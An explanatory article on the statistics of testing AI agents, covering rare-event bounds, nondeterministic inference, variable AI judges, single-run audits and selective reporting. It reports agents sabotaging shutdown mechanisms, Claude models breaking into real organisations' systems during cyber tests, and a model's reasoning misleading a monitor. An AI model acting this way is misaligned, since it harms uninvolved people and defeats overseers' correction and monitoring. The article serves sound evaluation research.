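The evidence on agents comes from a narrower test. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for slightly altered but innocent instructions that lead a computer-using agent to do harm. Researchers reran 152 cases in which an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku had done harm, five times each. The agent did harm in 57.6% of the new runs, and in at least one new run for 87.5% of the cases.

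If every case had the same 57.6% rate, about 98.6% of them would have produced harm at least once in five runs. The actual figure was lower, which means that the rates differed a lot between cases. Some instructions probably led to harm nearly every time, while others rarely did and got into the sample because the agent happened to fail on the first attempt. In 19 of the 152 cases, the harm never recurred. A tester who reran only those cases could conclude that the original reports were wrong.

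Some tests of character give much steadier results. *GYROval* (2026) had 20 models choose between two options in short dilemmas about values. At temperature 0, the median model repeated its choice about 99.5% of the time, and the least consistent did so 91.7% of the time. A choice between two options leaves far less room for variation than an agent's work with tools, so these figures are weak evidence of whether an agent would act on the same values every time.

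Overall results can also stay steady when individual verdicts change. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between runs at temperature 0. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the study's main summary measure moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

### What a clean test rules out

Rare behaviour is harder to measure than frequent flips, because it doesn't appear in most tests. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. A behaviour with a 1% probability therefore has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300.

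A test that finds no cases gives a 95% upper bound on the rate, by the same calculation as for programs that all behave alike. When the rate is small, the bound is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Upper 95% bound after no cases | Cases per million uses at that bound |
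|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% | 0.01% | 100 |

A tester who sees no cases of a behaviour in 300 runs still can't rule out 10,000 cases in a million uses. That upper bound assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the grader recognises every case. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. If all 300 runs use one scenario, the bound applies only to that scenario.

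*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a short test can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

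With so many replies, even rare mistakes by the AI judge matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. But the Olmo result suggests that this judge made fewer mistakes. If its false alarm rate was the same for every model, that rate can't have exceeded about one in 50,000, or more of Olmo's requests would have had a flagged reply. False alarms at that rate would explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

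### Forecasting from small samples

Developers can't run a billion tests before a release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk at large scale from a small test. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce an unwanted behaviour, rather than recording whether it did so once. A query with a one-in-a-thousand chance is much more likely to cause trouble in use than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, but a single sample would usually show nothing for either.

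Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly the risk of the worst query among $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, suggests a simple pattern for many kinds of data:

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended the curve to larger $n$.

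Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. As $n$ rises tenfold from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold rise, the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The test would thus forecast a noticeable risk even though the behaviour probably never appeared in it.

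The researchers tested the method on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, with up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the riskiest ten.

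A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities. The chance of any useful harmful answer is higher, and measuring it takes repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst query's chance of getting a harmful reply would exceed 50%.

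Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in open-ended situations. They also assume in all their forecasts that later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

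Angell and colleagues replaced the particular sentence with an estimate of how likely any harmful answer is. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled $k$ replies from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model write reply $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write than the altered model counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. This method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered single replies from models without a reasoning stage. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*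 (2026) takes a related approach for agentic models given one fixed input.

Such an estimate may hold for only one wording. When the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to one of the requests rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which includes two frontier models, likewise found that estimates of rare behaviour vary substantially with the set of prompts a tester draws from.

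Testers can get realistic prompts from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, they repeated the count on its real conversations.

The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where it could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts were right 54% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies,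 and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Such differences are a bigger problem for agents, because their tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, because many rates barely changed.

The sample is still too small for the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. But realistic prompts do help keep a model from recognising that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating that test gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests rather than in real use. An AI detector recognised at least 98.9% of the runs in every conventional test as tests, and mistook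 only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

### When the scenario is ambiguous

A test can also measure the wrong thing because its instructions are underspecified. If a scenario has several readings, the measured rate of a behaviour $B$ is

$$P(B)=\sum_i P(\text{reading }i)\,P(B\mid\text{reading }i).$$

Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 16% of runs. It may misunderstand the instruction in those runs, or it may always understand the instruction but refuse in those runs. The score is the same in both cases, but the agent is defying an instruction only in the second.

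This problem arose in a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. An agent solving a series of maths problems learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions.

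| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the agent must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, but shutdown means deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the agent has submitted its answers | 100% |

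The 93% in the top row includes every run in which the model did anything other than request the next problem straight away, even if it only tried to save its results first, so not all of these runs were sabotage. Still, the model's written reasoning supports the explanation that it didn't know which instruction took priority. In the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs.

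Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. In an online reply, a Palisade researcher agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task, and said that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. The researcher added that an instruction to prioritise shutdown had not stopped resistance in every model Palisade tested, and that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour doesn't explain the behaviour.

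A commenter on the study objected that an agent that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what safety researchers have long warned about, even if a clear order can override it. One author replied that the agent's reasoning is tied to a particular task, and that the test gives no additional evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. They disagree mainly about whether this narrower behaviour is a sign of worse to come, and less about the data.

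Changing the wording raised compliance from 7% to 100%, so the original score mostly reflected how the model weighed two conflicting instructions. The ambiguous version is still useful, because people regularly give agents unclear instructions, and Ji and colleagues found that agents often act on a wrong guess. A tester should report both results, using the ambiguous version to measure the risk of such accidents and the clear version to measure defiance.

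Repeating an ambiguous test may not reveal the ambiguity, because semantic collapse can make a misreading look like a firm disposition.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

Testers usually use another model to judge whether a long transcript shows deception or flattery, and that judge's verdicts can vary too. In Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. With replies from Llama, this happened for only one request in 643, so a judge may be consistent on one model's replies but not on another's.

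*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that measures both kinds of variation. A tester describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios, simulates the user and the software in each one, and has a judge score the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. They did three separate sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour, and the three results were mostly close.

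Individual scenarios were less stable. When the researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the scores varied most in scenarios whose average was in the middle of the scale. This is partly arithmetic, since an average can be close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all the scores are close to it. But a tester still learns little from one run of a borderline scenario.

They also had several judges score the same transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially for self-preservation and for reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and its ratings were most reliable at the two ends of the scale.

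Results also depend on which model runs the scenarios, known as the investigator. One artificial quirk made a model grow increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The scores of models with and without this quirk differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the investigator and by about 6 points with other investigators. Changing how much the investigator reasoned also reordered three of four Claude models on a test of bias in their own favour, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

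Testers have begun to use several judges. According to *Petri*, an online summary of another Anthropic tool, version 2.0 has models from three companies score each transcript and averages their scores. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents with four judges and draws error bars from the lowest judge's result to the highest, so the bars show disagreement between judges, not variation between runs. The intervals in *AgentS4D* (2026), which covers 6,560 agent runs, reflect only the choice of tasks.

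Averaging judges' verdicts may not be enough to measure rare behaviour. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It would flag 1.00% of runs from a model that never misbehaves and 1.09% from a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. Only about one in twelve of the second model's flagged runs would be a real case, so someone has to check the flagged transcripts to estimate how often it misbehaves.

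### Large differences and claims of absence

Large differences in rates can be detected despite this variation. With the usual 80% chance of detection, about 29 runs of each agent are enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 10%. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each, and distinguishing 0.02% from 0.01% takes about 235,000. The jump from 7% to 84% in the shutdown test is far too large to be due to chance, however it is interpreted.

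Developers' audits are large enough for some of these comparisons. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. That is roughly enough to detect a doubling in the overall rate of a behaviour from 1% to 2%. But with about two sessions per scenario, the audit has an 81% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs of one scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. To tell whether a slight change is real, we need to know how much the score varies when the same model is audited again.

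Claims that a behaviour is absent are much weaker. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports one kind of misbehaviour in below 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in a million. The card also reports that monitoring found no malicious actions, evasion of oversight or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). How much this rules out depends on how many completions were monitored and what share of real cases the monitor would have caught. If it had covered a million completions and could recognise half of all cases, the true rate could still be as high as six in a million.

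## Can an agent's run be repeated exactly?

An overseer who catches a rare failure, such as an agent deleting an archive in one run out of ten, will usually want to see it happen again. Exact repetition means getting the same tokens and actions, which an investigator needs to trace a failure to a particular step or to check that a log is genuine. For performance scores and behavioural tests, it is enough that a fresh set of runs shows about the same rates of success or misbehaviour, even if no single run recurs. To confirm a research finding, an independent attempt should reach the same conclusion, preferably with a different model or method, because an exact rerun would repeat any mistakes in the original.

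For example, repeating a run exactly would not have exposed the disagreement over trading volume among Gao and Xiao's agents, because an agent that measured volume in dollars would have done so every time.

### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

Temperature 0 removes the random draw between tokens, but it doesn't remove rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so the order of addition slightly changes its probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that can change which one the model picks.

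In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same task. They could only speculate about the cause in models hosted by other companies. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output repeated exactly.

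Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the variation in a model's answers to changes in the server's load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on the load. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, which changes the rounding. The variation looks random to each user, who controls only one of the requests, but a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers. The paper rejects the popular explanation that answers vary because a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results in that order. The calculations that produce a model's output don't normally depend on which core finishes first.

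In the lab's experiment, the model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would differ somewhere more than 92% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

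The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when a model relates a new token to the 1,000 before it, ordinary software may split the work into four chunks of 250 to use idle cores, and into a different number when the server is busier. The lab's version always uses chunks of 256, so it makes three full chunks and one of 232. *CoRun* (2026) defines software as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

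### Precision and cached text

Storing numbers with more digits also makes runs more repeatable. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 in 12 setups that differed in batch size and the type and number of graphics chips. With one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

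Yuan and colleagues also show a model's choice changing between two words with close probabilities. In one BF16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation, and the measurements fit the batch explanation too.

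Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision makes flips rare, even across different hardware. Batch invariance eliminates them, but only while the hardware and software stay the same.

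Agents resend their whole growing history to the model in every round, and servers save time by reusing their calculations for text they have already processed. This prefix caching can also change an agent's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature 0, with one request on the server at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten combinations of model, number format and software. With caching, Qwen2.5-7B departed from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about 4 bits.

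Compression hardly increased the number of near-ties. The main cause was the arithmetic that the software llama.cpp uses for compressed weights, which increased the difference between cached and uncached calculations. Serving the same 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic lowered the rate to 33.4%.

Two runs that both use the cache can also differ from each other. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of earlier conversations. With that store on, 31 of 80 tasks went differently the second time, compared with only one when it was off. Restoring the cache to the same state made the output repeat exactly every time. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on both the request and what the server had processed earlier, which users rarely see.

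Some of these differences do not affect the result. On 500 school mathematics problems with 4-bit weights, caching changed the text of 45.4% of the answers but changed whether the answer was correct in only 12 cases, with no clear change in overall accuracy. The models were too weak at the tool-use tasks to show whether caching makes agents succeed more or less often.

### What software and providers offer

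People who run open models themselves can now turn on a mode that makes outputs repeat exactly. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has such a mode in beta (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*). SGLang, another such program, has one that is off by default (SGLang, *Deterministic Inference*). Both modes also work above temperature 0, always giving the same text for the same prompt and seed if the user supplies a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials, a single prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

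Deterministic modes slow models down by widely varying amounts. SGLang's mode was 34% slower on average in those 2025 tests, which used a small model on one chip. On larger models spread over four chips, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured built-in deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The paper's own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps fast routines that are already batch-invariant, rather than restricting the server to a few slow ones, and stops the batch from influencing which routine the server uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise describes batch-invariant software for both training and serving, with minimal loss of speed. If these results hold more widely, speed will no longer be a good reason to forgo exact repetition when investigating an open model.

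Users of commercial services have much less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that changes when the company reconfigures its servers, but says that repeatable output is only a best effort. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match. According to a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one of its interfaces and left it out of the newer one. Cohere's *Predictable outputs* says that the same seed will produce the same tokens until a model update invalidates the seed. *Method*, a page in Anthropic's software documentation, notes that output is not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

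### What an agent's run adds

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything it depends on:

$$y=F(x,s;M,D,T;B).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the serving software and hardware, $T$ a set of fixed technical settings, and $B$ the state of the batch and cache. Batch invariance means that changing $B$ doesn't change $y$. For an agent, the prompt in each round is the history $h_t$, which grows with every action $a_t$ and tool output $o_t$:

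$$a_t=F(h_t,s;M,D,T),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,o_t).$$

So even a deterministic model repeats a run only if every tool call returns the same output as before. An exact repeat requires the following records.

| What to keep | Why a repeat can fail without it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including the tool descriptions | A single changed word changes the model's probabilities |
| The seed and all settings | Defaults change between model versions |
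| The model version | Providers update and retire models |
| The version of the serving software, and the type and number of chips | Each can change the order of addition |
| The batch and cache state, or batch-invariant software | Other users' requests and earlier work affect the rounding |
| Every tool output | A website or database may return something else later |
| A copy of the files, clock setting and network conditions | "Older than seven days" selects different files a week later |

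To repeat a run, an investigator can feed the recorded tool outputs back to the agent, or restore a saved copy of the environment and let the tools run again. Recorded outputs are enough only if the agent repeats every action, because the recording has no output for a new one, such as listing a different folder. A restored environment can respond to new actions, but it can't include other companies' websites or services, so many investigations will need both a saved copy of the machine and recordings of the responses it received from outside.

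Commercial models add their own restrictions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the service leaves the text of the model's reasoning blank by default, so a log may not show why the agent acted. If an investigator continues a saved conversation with most other models, the service first removes the earlier reasoning. It also checks whether anything before a piece of reasoning has changed, so an investigator can't freely edit an earlier message to see whether the agent would have acted differently. If a request doesn't set the reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 uses "medium", whereas the previous version used "high".

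The model may also become unavailable. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a launch date of April 16, 2026 on Amazon's cloud service and guarantees availability only until April 16, 2027. A court case or safety investigation could easily take longer than a year. Anyone who has an open model's weights can keep them indefinitely, but to run the model they also need to keep compatible software and chips.

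### Checking which model wrote a text

Exact repetition would also let an outsider check that a provider used the model it promised and not a cheaper substitute. The outsider can feed the recorded tokens to their own copy of the model, without generating the text again, and compare the probability of each token with the one the provider reported. Because the tokens are fixed, an early rounding difference can't change the ones that follow.

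Standard software makes even this comparison inexact. Xin and colleagues report that when a training program recomputed text that a server had generated, the probabilities matched bit for bit for only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens. With their system, all of them matched. Without such a system, a checker has to tolerate small differences, so a slightly altered model might pass.

Over many tasks, a checker could probably distinguish an altered model from ordinary numerical noise by how often the runs differ, but a mismatch on one task would be weak evidence. In the caching experiments, switching the cache on at 16 bits changed the course of 37.4% of tasks, although the model was the same. A copy with its weights compressed to about 4 bits took a different course from the original in 77 of 80 tasks, even with caching off and 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison covers only one small model, and a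 checker needs the weights, which the makers of closed models don't release.

### Repeatable runs and typical runs

Fixing the seed lets an overseer repeat a run and check it, but that run may not be typical. If the disk-space agent deletes the archive in one run out of ten, an overseer who picks one seed will probably get a run without the deletion, and repeating it will give the same result every time. A tester could easily test only one seed by accident, because SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user chooses another. Thirty runs with different seeds would have about a 96% chance of including at least one deletion, and the tester could then replay that run exactly.

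The same distinction affects benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and compared average scores across six setups. On one mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B's average over 16 runs had a standard deviation between setups of 0.7 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. They conclude that BF16 may require more runs for the same statistical confidence. But a standard deviation of zero probably means that the FP32 setups repeated the same 16 random draws. This makes the score easy to check, but getting closer to the model's true success rate takes more draws or more problems. Yuan and colleagues' main advice is to sample many runs and report error bars where resources allow, which is a better way to estimate that rate than a single run at temperature 0.

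A repeatable run is also repeatable only for the exact wording of its request. If rounding alone can turn "know" into "have", then replacing "remove old backups" with "delete old backups" can also change what an agent does. The effect can be very large, as Angell and colleagues found with reworded harmful requests. Deterministic software would give each wording the same answer every time, but a tester who tried only the original wording would not see that the answers differ.

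## What can an auditor conclude from one run?

An auditor often has the record of only one run. If the record is complete, it shows what the agent did, such as which commands it ran and which files it deleted. If a rule applies, the auditor can also judge whether the agent broke it. But one record doesn't show how likely the behavior was, what caused it, or whether it would happen again.

Sometimes the instructions don't even contain a rule that an auditor can judge the run against. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The instructions also didn't list the systems the models were allowed to attack. An auditor can prove the break-ins from the logs, but needs a standard from outside the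 instructions, such as not harming uninvolved people, to call them misconduct.

How much an auditor can learn from one run about the rate of misconduct depends on how the run was selected. If the auditor picks a run at random and finds misconduct, the rate is unlikely to be below 5%, because at such a rate a random pick would contain misconduct less than one time in twenty. If someone forwarded the run because it contained misconduct, the auditor can conclude only that the rate isn't zero.

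In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding three of the incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. *Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. A transcript of such conduct would look similarly alarming whichever set it came from, and an auditor could not tell from it that the conduct was thousands of times more common in the 43 runs than in the 141,006. An auditor who received one of the 43 runs at random would have had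 a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### Decisions missing from the report

An auditor who reads only the agent's final report knows even less. *ForkSCOPE* (September 2026) measured how much such a reader would miss in 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data. AI models split each analyst's script into decisions, searched the written report for sentences describing each decision, and grouped decisions that answered the same question. Two options counted as alternatives at the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't use both in one script.

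The scripts contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, at 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. The researchers called a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and the analyses were sufficiently divided there. They measured the division by the effective number of options,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of analyses that chose option $i$, and "never reached this fork" counts as an option. The threshold was 1.5, which an 80/20 split just misses at 1.47. Seventeen forks qualified.

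From the reports alone, a reader could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human analysts' decisions. When an agent's report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human analysts. For a typical agent analysis with 18 decisions, the reader would learn of 11 or 12, with about 11 described correctly.

Only 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, meaning the analyst made them in code and never stated them. The rest of the gap is probably decisions that the reports describe too vaguely for a reader to identify without the code.

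Of the agents' technical decisions, how to estimate standard errors best predicted whether they would declare the hypothesis supported. This decision can determine whether the same estimate counts as statistically significant. In a statistical model, the technical decisions together explained 49% of the variance in verdicts. The standard-error decision accounted for 11 of those 49 percentage points, and the next most important decision accounted for 4. Because the agents chose their own options, these figures show association, not causation.

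The final script can also be incomplete, because some agents searched for a suitable analysis outside the script they delivered. An auditor would see that search only in the full trajectory. A fixed checklist can miss decisions too. The list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same analyses had no counterpart for 60% of the most common decision points.

### AI auditors vary too

Reading hundreds of scripts takes people a long time, so auditors increasingly use AI models to read them, but the models' readings also vary. ForkSCOPE repeated the final grouping step on identical input, and the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The groupings had an average agreement of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

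Most of the disagreement was about rare forks. The researchers also ran the whole process twice from scratch, and all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses in one version appeared identically in the other. An AI auditor of this kind is therefore more reliable on common choices than on unusual ones, which may be the most important to find.

Changing the AI reader had a larger effect. Replacing Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet roughly doubled the share of decisions counted as silent, and the researchers have not established which reading is closer to the truth. If one reader finds that 8% of an agent's decisions are silent and a different reader finds 16% for another agent, the whole difference could come from the readers. Using the same reader for both agents would make the comparison fairer. Anthropic also trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single AI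 grader.

People are not clearly more consistent than the AI process. Two human raters agreed 82% of the time on whether two pieces of code implemented the same decision, and two versions of the AI process agreed 85% of the time.

What an agent writes can also mislead an AI auditor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model was in a simulation. They caught the other incidents.

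### Choosing which run to show

Variation between runs lets people choose the result they want. The pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one of k runs supports a claim, with the share of runs that support it in place of the success rate.

| Share of runs that support the claim | At least one in 5 runs | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
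| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

If 30% of runs support a claim, someone who runs the agent ten times can almost always get a supporting analysis to publish. Runs in Gao and Xiao's experiment typically cost about $3 each, so ten would cost about $30. The published run is genuine, so its log is complete and its code works. An audit of that run alone could find nothing wrong, and repeating its analysis exactly would reproduce the result.

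A supporting run loses nearly all of its value as evidence if it was picked from many runs because it supported the claim. Suppose 80% of runs would support the claim if it were true, and 30% would if it were false. If a reader starts with even odds, a supporting result from a single run raises the probability that the claim is true to 73%. A supporting run picked from ten raises it only to 51%, because ten runs would almost certainly have produced at least one whether or not the claim was true.

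Readers can detect selective reporting only if the publisher discloses how many runs they started, including failed and abandoned ones, and what each run concluded. "Three of ten runs supported the claim" gives a very different impression from one supporting report. Readers also need to know what rule the publisher used to choose the reported run, whether they set it before seeing any results, and which other wordings of the instruction they tried. They need the run's full trajectory as well, because an agent can try many analyses within one run and report only the best.

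A dishonest publisher could understate the number of runs, so a log held by someone else, such as the model's provider, would be stronger evidence. An auditor without such a log can run the task again with the same agent, data and wording. If only 30% of runs support the claim, the chance that at least four of five new runs would support it is about 3%.

People can select runs in the same way to support or dispute a safety claim. The disk-space agent deletes the archive in one run out of ten, so a developer can easily present a clean run, and a critic who runs it often enough can present a deletion.

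### Replaying an incident

After an incident, investigators can learn more by returning to a point in the record and letting the agent continue from there many times. Unlike exact repetition, this kind of replay lets the continuations differ, so that investigators can count how often the conduct recurs. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the count estimates $P(B\mid h_t)$, the chance of behaviour $B$ from that point on. The chance of $B$ for the whole task, given only the instruction $d$, is

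$$P(B\mid d)=\sum_{h_t}P(h_t\mid d)\,P(B\mid h_t).$$

A behaviour can recur in nearly every replay from a given point in a run but still be rare overall, if runs seldom reach that point. Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because the history already contains harmful behaviour for it to continue.

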